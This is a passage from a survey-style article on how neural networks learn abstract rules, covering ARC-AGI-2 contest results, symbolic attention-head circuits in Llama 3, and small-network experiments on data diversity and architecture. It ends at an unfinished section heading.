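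AlexNot, a search program with no learned weights, solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. TRM solved about nine. AlexNot's programmers could see the public puzzles, so its score on hidden ones could be lower. But if such a program can beat TRM on these puzzles, TRM's score is weak evidence that the network had acquired anything like human abstraction. AlexNot's programmers supplied its abstractions, with some help from Claude on the code.

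Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They take this as a sign that search and networks work better together than apart. But the gain may be smaller than it looks. When Nguyen and Trinh ran the released version of NVARC alone, it averaged 28.96%, and repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If Case and Danger used that version, NVARC alone would reach 31.53% by chance in roughly one run out of ten.

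### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize's annual contest limits computation at answer time, which makes it a partial test of how much scale the harder puzzles need. Entries must run without internet access on four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and finish 240 hidden puzzles within twelve hours. NVARC won in 2025 with a score of 24.03%. NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, says it used a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. The model trained on 3.26 million puzzle variants, many derived from synthetic puzzles, and trained again on each test puzzle.

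The results of 4 December 2026 were far higher. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's score is within a few points of the best commercial models.

Faisal does not give the sizes of the winning models, but the hardware limits them. The four processors together have 96 gigabytes of memory. A parameter takes at least half a byte in the compressed formats that contestants use, so at most about 190 billion parameters fit, and fewer if the model needs memory for its reasoning. The winners could hardly have run a model with trillions of parameters, but they probably didn't use one as small as TRM either. In the contest's other track, on the games of ARC-AGI-3, the three leading entries in June all ran pre-trained models with 27 or 31 billion parameters, according to ARC Prize.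 One of those entries came from Tufa Labs, which later finished second on ARC-AGI-2.

Nguyen and Trinh tried three sizes of model under the contest's limits, and their results suggest what size contributes:

| Model | Parameters | Hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, with further training | 4 billion | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, with 6 billion active per token | 56.67% |

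The scores rise with the total number of parameters, but the models also differ in method, since NVARC writes its grid directly while the other two reason at length first. Test-time computation strongly affects the 27-billion-parameter model's score. Without the contest's time limit, it scored about 42% at its highest reasoning effort and 23% at low effort. Under the limit, Nguyen and Trinh raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by using the available time better and having the model check its answers with short programs.

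The largest model is made of many small sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. To free memory for longer reasoning, Nguyen and Trinh deleted at least a quarter of the experts, chosen partly by which ones the model used on ARC puzzles. The pruned model still got their best score. Many of a general model's parameters apparently contribute little to solving these puzzles, as one would expect if they mainly serve other tasks.

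More synthetic data didn't help the 4-billion-parameter model. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules and checked that each rule behaved differently from the others. Training on these puzzles never gave better results than training on 1,920 real ones. The rules were diverse, but the grids were unlike ARC's. Only 10% of the synthetic pairs had an output with the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public test set. NVARC had also already been trained on many synthetic puzzles, so this is weak evidence against synthetic data for a network trained from scratch.

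The contest's limits apply only while a model is answering, so a team can enter one that a company spent months training on trillions of tokens. The contest therefore shows that modest hardware is enough at answer time to solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, but not how much training a solver needs beforehand. Networks trained from scratch give better evidence about that. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. It has about eleven times as many parameters as TRM and scored more than four times as high, though on different puzzles. It was more than 55 points behind Chen's system.

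## A circuit for abstract rules inside Llama 3

A large language model, a tiny recursive network and a search program can all fill in the same grid correctly, so a correct answer doesn't show how the solver found it. Researchers can test how a model finds its answer more directly by changing its internal signals. If the model follows a rule, some signal should stand for a role, such as "the item that came first", whatever word fills that role, rather than depending on the particular words, as it would if the model only matched familiar text. Moving the role signal into another prompt should then change the answer predictably.

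In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. One of them, Taylor Webb, had led the GPT-3 analogy experiments but could not examine GPT-3's internals.

### Patterns of nonsense

The main task was to continue a pattern of random tokens. This prompt has the same form as theirs:

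```
dop  ^ rell ^ dop
mund ^ ix   ^ mund
sar  ^ tev  ^
```

The third item repeats the first under the ABA rule, so the answer is "sar". Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, and the answer would be "tev". After two examples, Llama was right 95% of the time.

Because the tokens were random and no two examples in a prompt shared any, the model could not rely on associations from its training text. Ordinary induction heads would not be enough either. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it, but the tokens that followed earlier carets all belong to finished examples, except "tev", which is the wrong answer. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols.

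### Three kinds of attention head

An attention head copies information from one position in a text to another. It gives each position a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The better one position's query matches another's key, the more of the second position's value the head copies to the first. The head can therefore use one kind of information to find a match and copy a different kind. For example, it might match two identical words but copy only the position of the earlier one.

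Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. Yang and colleagues propose that some of them solve the pattern in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example. At the second "dop", they attend to the first "dop" and copy its position in the example but not its identity. The second "dop" now carries a label that amounts to "A".
2. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads work at the final caret, where the model has to answer. They attend to the last item of each finished example, find the label A there, and predict that A comes next.
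3. In later layers, retrieval heads use the label A to find the matching item in the unfinished example. They copy "sar", which becomes the answer.

The label works like a variable in a computer program, which refers to a value stored elsewhere. The number-copying network in Marcus's book lacked this ability.

### Moving a role between prompts

To test the proposal, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token has a different role:

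```
Prompt 1 (ABA)         Prompt 2 (ABB)
dop  ^ rell ^ dop      rell ^ dop  ^ dop
mund ^ ix   ^ mund     ix   ^ mund ^ mund
sar  ^ tev  ^          tev  ^ sar  ^
```

The examples in the two prompts end in the same tokens, and the answer to both prompts is "sar". But "sar" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. The team ran the second prompt, recorded a head's output, and substituted it for the same head's output in the first prompt. The model's answer should stay the same if the head carries the token's identity, but move towards "tev", which has role B in the first prompt, if the head carries the role.

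They measured the change with a causal mediation score. It uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

score = (logit of "tev" − logit of "sar", after the swap) − (the same difference before it)

Suppose "sar" has a logit of 12 and "tev" a logit of 9, and the swap changes them to 11 and 10. The score is (10 − 11) − (9 − 12) = 2. The swap has multiplied the odds of "tev" against "sar" by e², or about 7.4, but "sar" is still more likely. A positive score therefore means that a head pushes the answer in the expected direction, but not necessarily far enough to change it. The strongest individual heads scored roughly 0.5 to 1.2, so many heads evidently contribute.

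Swaps at the ends of the finished examples had an effect in early layers, and swaps at the final caret had an effect in intermediate layers, as expected from the first two stages. To test the third stage, the team used two ABA prompts whose unfinished examples had their items in opposite orders, so the rule was the same but the answer differed. The effect appeared in later layers. The team used a statistical test to set the threshold high enough that the probability of any head passing it by chance was below 5%.

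### Attention, similarity and disabled heads

The heads also attended to the positions the proposal predicts. At the last item of a finished example, the symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item under ABA and to the second item under ABB. This attention was sharper in the second example than in the first.

Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same, even if the tokens differ. They correlated the observed similarities with the pattern expected for roles and the pattern expected for tokens:

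| Heads | Match with roles | Match with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads kept some information about the token, so their labels are not purely abstract. But part of the signal does seem to be abstract, because a simple classifier trained to predict the role from the outputs of the first two kinds of head was over 98% accurate on prompts made of entirely different tokens.

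Finally, the team disabled heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for each of the three kinds of head. When they disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same result. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads for the task, though it may need them for other tasks too.

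### Letters and words

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages when Llama solved letter-string puzzles and word analogies. The puzzles required moving the last letter forward or the first letter back. The analogies used synonyms and opposites, such as "energetic" and "idle".

The individual heads differed more across rules than the stages did. A symbolic induction head that scored high on one letter rule tended to score high on the other (correlation 0.57), but for synonyms and opposites the correlation was −0.63. So Llama does not seem to have one set of heads for all abstract rules.

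The letter puzzles also needed an extra step, because the answer may contain a letter that isn't in the unfinished example. Llama appears to retrieve the original letter and then change it in the later layers, outside the attention heads. This gives some support to Webb's side in the dispute over shuffled alphabets, which treated finding the right role and counting along the alphabet as separate skills. The support is limited because these puzzles used the ordinary alphabet.

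### Size, text and examples

The team tested 13 models from four families. The Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Given ten examples, they were all almost perfect at the ABA and ABB patterns, and all had the three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had heads that passed the test for the second and third stages, but only a few weak symbol abstraction heads under ABA and none under ABB.

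Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only at a certain scale, of either the model or its training data. The number of parameters is the less likely cause. The largest GPT-2 is twelve times the size of the smallest and still lacks a robust first stage, while the smallest Gemma 2 has one and is not much larger than the largest GPT-2. Gemma 2 is also five years newer and was trained on far more text. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) reports an "abstraction head" in a model with two layers, so very small networks can learn something similar with suitable training data.

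Model size may matter more when the prompt has few examples. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel tested smaller models on the same kinds of patterns and letter strings. The table combines her letter-string results with Yang's for the largest model. Each prompt had two examples, and an answer counted as correct only if all three letters were right.

| Model | Last letter forward | First letter back |
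|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 89.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.4% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.2% | 82.0% |

With ten examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama got every problem of both kinds right, so extra examples could more than make up for its smaller size.

Wessel wanted to know whether the examples bring new heads into use or strengthen an existing circuit. In Gemma, accuracy on ABA patterns rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten, yet mostly the same heads had the highest scores throughout, and their scores grew up to eightfold. She found the same three stages in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, although the order of the leading heads changed more in Qwen.

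She then recorded the circuit's signals from prompts with ten examples and put them into prompts with one example or none. These are the results for ABA:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with signals | One example | One example, with signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1% | 56% | 17% | 88% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0% | 44% | 27% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3% | 72% | 60% | 95% |

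These gains overstate how much of the rule the signals carry, because the retrieval heads' signals may contain the answer. In Gemma, moving only the retrieval heads' signals raised one-example accuracy to 67%. A better test is to move only the symbolic induction heads' signals, from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. In Llama, this raised one-example accuracy from 60% to 83%, the same gain as with signals from a prompt with matching tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, accuracy rose to 54% and 56%, well below the accuracy with matching tokens. On this test, the signal seems to be fully abstract in Llama and only partly abstract in the other two models.

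Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit already present in the weights. She notes that her method finds only components that distinguish the two rules, so it could miss others that both rules need. The task is little more than choosing which of two items to copy. She repeated the search on letter strings, but only in Gemma. The leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads there were the same as before, but the symbol abstraction heads were different.

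### The same relation in another format

Yang's patterns all had the same layout, so the experiments could not show whether the labels persist when the format changes. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (correlation 0.86). A function vector summarizes the task in a prompt, and adding it to a model's signals on another prompt can make the model do that task there.

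Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that function vectors change when the same relation appears in a multiple-choice question instead of an open one. Other attention heads produce what they call concept vectors, which represent a relation such as "opposite" in much the same way in both formats. But the researchers found no such stable representation for "previous" and "next", the relations that letter-string puzzles use.

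*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the comparison to seven relations, including cause and effect, and to questions in a second language. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the 20 heads that best represented relations across formats were among the 20 that most affected the answers.

One test mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, then gave the model "salty". Without an added vector, Llama favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding a function vector for opposites taken from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector from French questions instead boosted the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions boosted an opening bracket. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they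 came from.

Llama therefore has fairly abstract representations of some relations, but they are not the main cause of its answers. The heads that mainly cause the answers encode the relation together with the format. Concept vectors can still steer a model, though usually less strongly than function vectors from the matching format. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports that structured representations in the middle and late layers persist across contexts and help cause predictions, so the separation between abstract representations and the causes of answers may not hold for every kind of concept or task.

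### Where analogies break down

Repeating an item is much simpler than solving a full analogy. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined three open models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on problems such as "*Emma* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to...". The researchers kept problems like this one only if the model could name both authors when asked directly but could not name Orwell without the first pair. If the model then got the analogy wrong, the cause was probably a failure of analogy rather than a lack of knowledge.

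When the models were right, their internal signals at "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" usually contained the relation "author of". When they were wrong, that information was much weaker, although facts about each item were still present. To find out where the process failed, Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair with one that had worked in another problem. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors. For the remaining errors, they copied the signals from the second term, such as "Jane Austen", into the word "as", which corrected 26% to 38% of them. In those cases the models had apparently found the relation but not carried it over to the new item.

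The second figure is somewhat optimistic, because the team tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. Even so, 38% to 50% of the errors remained after both repairs. Lee and colleagues did not test people on these problems, but they contrast this result with earlier findings that people struggle mainly with finding a relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it.

They also compared short stories by counting pairs of words that were each other's closest match in the model's internal signals. When a model chose the right story, more words matched between the two analogous stories than between the original and a story that only shared its nouns. For example, "water" in a house matched "air" in the lungs. When the model was wrong, the superficially similar story had more matches in most layers. Surface similarity misleads people too, but mostly when they are recalling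 stories from memory, whereas the model had both candidates in front of it.

A model can also reach the right answer without anything like variables. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied analogies that rely on shared properties. Suppose a model learns that robins and finches have feathers, and then that robins lay eggs. They proved that training can make a simplified transformer's internal representations of "robin" and "finch" so similar that it also infers that finches lay eggs. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly supported this result. A correct analogy therefore does not by itself show that a model used the three-stage circuit.

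### Symbols in the model and in people

Yang and colleagues see their results as evidence that language models do more than retrieve approximate matches from their training text. This is well supported for the ABA and ABB patterns. They also draw lessons for both sides of the older dispute about networks and symbols. Llama's designers did not build in a symbol system, so Marcus seems to have been wrong that a network needs one from the start. But the network solved the problem by developing something like symbols, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that abstract thought requires them. The transformer's architecture helped somewhat, since attention already separates what a head matches from what it copies.

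These findings don't show that people use the same mechanism. Infants' success with such patterns shows that people can learn the rule, but it doesn't show how their brains represent it. A transformer also has a separate set of signals for every earlier token and can compare them all directly, while an infant has to remember the syllables it hears.

The circuit's imperfections might be a better place to look for a resemblance to human reasoning. Its labels carry traces of the particular tokens, and Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might explain why content affects models' reasoning, for example when a believable conclusion influences how they judge a syllogism. People's reasoning depends on content too, perhaps because their symbols are also approximate. When Llama got a pattern wrong, its symbolic induction heads represented the roles less clearly (a correlation of 0.49, compared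 with 0.63 when it was right). Nobody has yet shown that the same happens in people's brains when they make mistakes.

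## Data or architecture: networks trained from scratch

Yang and colleagues found the whole three-stage circuit for abstract rules in Gemma 2 but not in GPT-2, and the two models differ in both training text and architecture. To find out which difference mattered, researchers have to train networks from scratch, changing only the data or only the architecture. This would cost far too much with a model the size of Llama 3, so the experiments use small networks and artificial tasks.

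### Swapping a role

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt has five tokens, and the network has to predict the sixth. The first three tokens are a finished example, and the other two begin a new one:

```
dop rell dop    sar tev  →  sar    (ABA)
dop rell rell   sar tev  →  tev    (ABB)
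```

The tokens are random and change from prompt to prompt. The standard network has the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. After training, three of its attention heads behaved like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama 3, which label a token with its role (A or B).

Li and Webb then measured whether the network used this role to choose its answer. They averaged the internal signal at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The two averages therefore differ only because of the rule. In a new ABA prompt, they changed the signal at the third token in every layer:

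new signal = old signal − ABA average + ABB average

Suppose the signal consists of two numbers, which average (2, 0) in ABA prompts and (0, 2) in ABB prompts. If it is (2.3, 0.4) in one ABA prompt, the swap turns it into (0.3, 2.4). The swap keeps what was peculiar to that prompt and changes only the role. If the network now answers "tev" instead of "sar", the prompt has flipped. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network, after the swap, gives the answer that the other rule requires.

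A high flip rate is good evidence of an abstract signal, because the same change works whatever the tokens are. A low flip rate is weaker evidence against one, since the network might represent the role somewhere else. The signal also only needs to encode a yes or a no, because there are only two rules.

### More examples or more varied ones

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways and usually measured the flip rate when a network's accuracy first reached 95%.

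| What varied | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever had one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The vocabulary results separate the effect of the data's diversity from the effect of its amount. Every network in that experiment trained on 2 million distinct prompts, yet the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. With 10,000 tokens, 100,000 prompts were enough for a flip rate of 100%. A network with a small vocabulary may be able to learn what a repetition looks like for each token separately. That is much less practical with thousands of tokens, so a general comparison becomes the easier solution.

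The first row of the table is harder to interpret. Li and Webb count the number of distinct prompts as a kind of diversity, but it is also the most direct measure of how much training data there was. The vocabulary had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts with four different tokens each can contain at most 800 of them, so most of the test prompts must have included tokens the networks had never seen in training. These networks got their training prompts right but failed on new ones, so they had memorised the answers.

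The comparison between two rules and ten also changed more than the number of rules. The two rules were patterns of three tokens, while the ten were patterns of five, such as ABCBA, so the examples were longer and some had a third role. Either change might have discouraged shortcuts, even without the extra rules.

Low diversity seems to delay the abstract solution more than prevent it. Networks with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 reached high accuracy with a flip rate near zero, but the flip rate rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training them, a kind of late change called grokking.

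A much smaller network did not show this delay. With 50 tokens, when accuracy levelled off, the flip rate was 96% for a network of about half a million parameters and 0% for the 86-million-parameter network. The larger network's flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps as its accuracy had taken. Li and Webb suggest that the small network was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. In this experiment, extra parameters let the network solve the task sooner, but also made it easier to solve without abstraction.

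### A shortcut that fails when the roles are reversed

The last row of the table concerns tokens that have only one role during training. Suppose "dop" and "sar" are always A, and "rell" and "tev" are always B. A network can then ignore the first two tokens. If the third token belongs to the A group, it copies the fourth token, and if the third belongs to the B group, it copies the fifth. Li and Webb tested for such shortcuts by reversing the groups:

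| Prompt | Shortcut's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ABA: dop rell dop, sar tev | sar | sar |
| Training, ABB: dop rell rell, sar tev | tev | tev |
| Reversed, ABA: rell dop rell, tev sar | sar | tev |
| Reversed, ABB: rell dop dop, tev sar | tev | sar |

The shortcut, which always gives the right answer in training, always gives the wrong one after the reversal. Someone who tested the network only on prompts like its training prompts would see nearly perfect accuracy and could easily conclude that it had learned the rule.

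With a vocabulary of 100 and two rules, networks failed the reversed test if every token had a fixed role in training. With a large vocabulary, they passed even when every token had a fixed role, perhaps because the shortcut requires memorising which group each token belongs to, which is harder with 10,000 tokens.

A network could still pass the reversed test without comparing the tokens in the example, by using a different shortcut. It could answer with whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same group as the third. For "rell dop rell, tev sar", this gives the right answer, "tev". The flip rate could help detect this shortcut, but the main text doesn't give the vocabulary size for the fall from 98% to near 0%.

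Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a second task, in which a network has to connect things with their properties. For example, given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it should answer "tall". In this task, the swap changed which pair the network looked up. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger ones. It fell from 100% to 44% when every token could only be a thing or only a property. The fall was much smaller than in the first task, which is encouraging because real text has this bias too ("Alice" is almost always a name).

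### Removing parts of the transformer

Li and Webb tested the architecture by removing features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, such as the separate queries, keys and values in its attention heads. They trained each altered network on 5 million prompts with a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feed-forward weights for each position | 100% |
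| The same numbers for query, key and value | 100% |
| A small learned network compares queries and keys | about 90% |
| No attention | 100% |

The network without attention is a multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest and simplest designs. It joins the signals from all the tokens into one long list and passes it through a few layers. It reached 100% accuracy in all five runs but took roughly 40,000 training steps to do so, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. At 24 prompts per step, that is about 960,000 prompts compared with 480,000.

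The transformer needed less data than the perceptron here, but by a rough count it took more computation to train, even though it took half as many steps. It has about 94 million parameters and applies most of them at each of five positions, whereas the perceptron has 17 million and uses each one about once per prompt.

The perceptron's flip rate is also slightly weaker evidence than the transformer's. A transformer has a separate signal for each position, so the swap can change only the third token's signal. The perceptron mixes the positions, so the swap has to change the whole list. A flip in the perceptron therefore shows that the list contains an abstract signal for the rule, but not that the network attached a role to the third token.

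The perceptron also has an advantage that Marcus's number-copying network lacked. It represents a token with the same list of numbers wherever the token appears in the prompt, and it uses that list again when it produces the token as an answer. What it learns about "dop" in one position can therefore help in another. This shared representation is part of the architecture, and none of the experiments removed it.

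Li and Webb acknowledge several other limits. Their networks developed only the first of the three stages found in Llama 3. Where Llama 3 uses symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, the standard transformer stored the two candidate answers in separate parts of its signal, then rotated them according to the rule so that the right one ended up where the output layer reads. They suspect the missing stages require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but have not tested this. No one knows how the perceptron implements its solution, or whether large models trained on mixed text go through the same phases.

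### Bursty data and recurrent networks

An earlier experiment found that both data and architecture mattered. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models learn from examples in a prompt without being trained to. They suspected the cause was the uneven way words appear in text. For example, a rare name may be absent from a thousand pages and then appear ten times on one page. This property is called burstiness.

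They trained networks on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character's type had already appeared three times. Each type kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look back at the earlier characters. The test used two new types of character, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so a network could label them correctly only by looking back.

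Transformers learned to look back at earlier examples in the input when the training data were bursty and included many rarely seen types. Increasing the number of types from 100 to 1,600 helped, and increasing it to 12,800 helped more. Giving each type several possible labels also helped, because it made memorising less useful. In most of these experiments, networks that were better at looking back were worse at remembering labels from training.

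A skewed distribution let one network do both. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of a type depend on its rank x:

frequency ∝ 1/x^alpha

When alpha is zero, all types are equally common, and the transformer looked back at the examples in its context but memorised none of the types. When alpha is one, the second most common type appears half as often as the first, and the tenth appears a tenth as often. The transformer then memorised the common types and still looked back for new ones. With a stronger skew, it stopped looking back, since a few types made up nearly all the data. Word frequencies in natural languages have an alpha of about one.

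To compare architectures, Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. The recurrent networks had the same number of layers and parameters as the transformer and were trained on the same data, with 1,600 equally common types and 90% bursty sequences. None ever beat chance on the new characters.

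Recurrent networks seemed unable to learn this until Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) repeated the experiment in *Is attention required for ICL?* with thirteen architectures and a wide range of settings. The recurrent networks still failed on average, but the best runs of all three kinds learned to look back when at least 90% of the sequences were bursty. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes to luck with the settings. Recurrent networks can therefore learn this from the same kind of data but seldom do, whereas several newer designs did so consistently.

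Even small differences between transformers had an effect. When half of the sequences were bursty, networks with Llama 2's design strongly favoured looking back, while those with GPT-2's design did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause is how each design represents the order of tokens. Part of the difference between GPT-2 and newer models might therefore come from such details, not only from the amount or variety of their training text.

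### Networks that pass on only relations

Another way to get abstract solutions is to design a network that can hardly learn anything else. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews designs whose later layers receive only the relations between items. If such a network sees pictures of a dog, a cat and a dog, it compares each pair and passes on "different, same, different". A plane, a car and a plane produce the same message, while an ABB pattern, such as dog, cat, cat, produces "different, different, same". Whatever the later layers learn from the animals therefore also works for the vehicles.

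One such design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, learned patterns like these from as few as four examples. Similar networks with a memory but no bottleneck needed about ten times as much data. In a harder test, networks trained on five of 100 objects and had to apply the rule to the other 95. The network with the bottleneck did well, but the transformer and the recurrent networks did not. Children can typically learn relational tasks from fewer than 20 examples, so on this measure the bottleneck made a network more human-like.

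The same network also learned to count somewhat as children do. Children usually learn to count out one object, then two, and so on, but after about five they quickly master larger numbers. The network had a similar turning point, but the transformer took about equally long to learn each new number, and a recurrent network took longer with each one.

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built a bottleneck into the transformer itself. An ordinary attention head and their version, the Abstractor, compute:

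ordinary attention: output_i = sum over j of R_ij × v(x_j)

Abstractor: output_i = sum over j of R_ij × s_j

R_ij is how strongly item i matches item j, and v(x_j) is information about item j. The Abstractor replaces v(x_j) with s_j, a label that identifies the item without describing it. In the simplest version, the label depends only on the item's position. Llama's symbol abstraction heads do much the same, so Li and Webb describe them as an Abstractor that develops on its own during training.

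The Abstractor needed far fewer examples to learn to sort lists of ten objects than a transformer with about as many parameters. A version with ordinary attention in place of the new kind also needed many more examples, so the new attention was probably the cause of the improvement. The Abstractor was also consistently more accurate than a transformer on five kinds of mathematics problem, such as expanding polynomials, where relations are only part of what a network has to learn.

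In another test, a network had to predict which of two objects came first in a fixed order of 64. It trained on up to half of the 4,096 possible pairs and had to infer the rest. The Abstractor learned to do this, but a multilayer perceptron, the kind of network that reached 100% in Li and Webb's experiment, couldn't learn it at all.

### What a network can learn, and how much data it needs

These results are compatible because the networks received very different amounts of data. Li and Webb's perceptron trained on 5 million prompts, in which each of the 10,000 tokens appeared about 2,000 times, while the perceptron in the ordering test trained on about 2,000 pairs. Li and Webb also did not test their networks on tokens withheld from training, whereas the relational bottleneck helped most when 95% of the objects were new. Li and Webb's experiments show that a plain network can learn an abstract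 signal when data are plentiful and varied. The other experiments concern how many examples it needs and whether its rule applies to items it has never seen.

*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) provides some of the missing evidence by varying both the diversity of the training data and the architecture. In one task, a network received pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden formula, and had to predict the output for a new input. Every kind of network memorised the formulas when the training data contained few of them, and learned to work out the formula from the examples when it contained many. The transformer made this switch with somewhat fewer formulas than the perceptron, as one would expect if architecture affects how much variety a network needs.

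Tong and Pehlevan compared networks by the computation they used, and the perceptron often did well. It beat the transformer on three relational tasks, such as finding the odd one out among six points. But the networks had unlimited new data, and Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to do better when data are limited. The perceptron also failed to learn in context on the hidden-formula task when the prompt had more than 26 examples, while the transformer still did fairly well. Li and Webb's five-token prompts are too short to reveal this weakness.

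A built-in bias can also be wrong for the task. A perceptron with a relational bottleneck learned fastest when the odd point was far from the others. It failed when the other points lay along a line and the odd one lay slightly off it, because its built-in comparisons didn't capture the line. Adding two more layers fixed the problem. Language requires so many kinds of relation that a designer could hardly anticipate them all, which may be one reason large language models use a general architecture and a lot of text.

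Training on varied data, which makes memorising harder, seems to work in a similar way to an architectural bias such as a bottleneck, which makes comparing easier. The tiny recursive networks that solved ARC puzzles also relied on varied data, namely altered copies of each puzzle.

### A small transformer and invented instructions

The best-known attempt to get rule-like behaviour from varied training is Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), which came three years before Li and Webb's. It addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks cannot combine familiar parts systematically. Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer with only 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language.

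In one language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, and "kiki" reverses the order of whatever is on either side of it. To carry out "lug fep kiki wif":

1. "Lug fep" gives blue, blue, blue.
2. "Wif" gives green.
3. "Kiki" puts the second part first, so the answer is green, blue, blue, blue.

The network received 14 instructions with their answers and had to answer ten new instructions. Its weights no longer changed at this stage, so it had to learn each new language from the prompt. Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people recruited online, who had no practice with other invented languages.

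| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network got these scores when it picked each answer at random, weighted by the probabilities it had assigned. When it always gave its most probable answer, the network from the best of ten training runs got everything right. GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 58% on the task in 2023.

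The network matches human accuracy impressively well for its size. Its match to human errors is less impressive because Lake and Baroni put similar errors into the training data at about the rate people make them. Even then, answers with one colour per word made up more than twice as large a share of the network's errors as of people's.

A comparison on existing benchmarks gives better evidence that training was responsible. In one benchmark, a network sees a single example of the command "jump" and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.3% of these wrong, compared with 0.2% for one trained on words whose meanings kept changing. Changing the meanings prevents a network from memorising them, much as letting tokens fill either role does in Li and Webb's task. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the transformer trained this way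 still got every benchmark question wrong when the answers had to be longer than those in training.

### New strings and unpractised lengths

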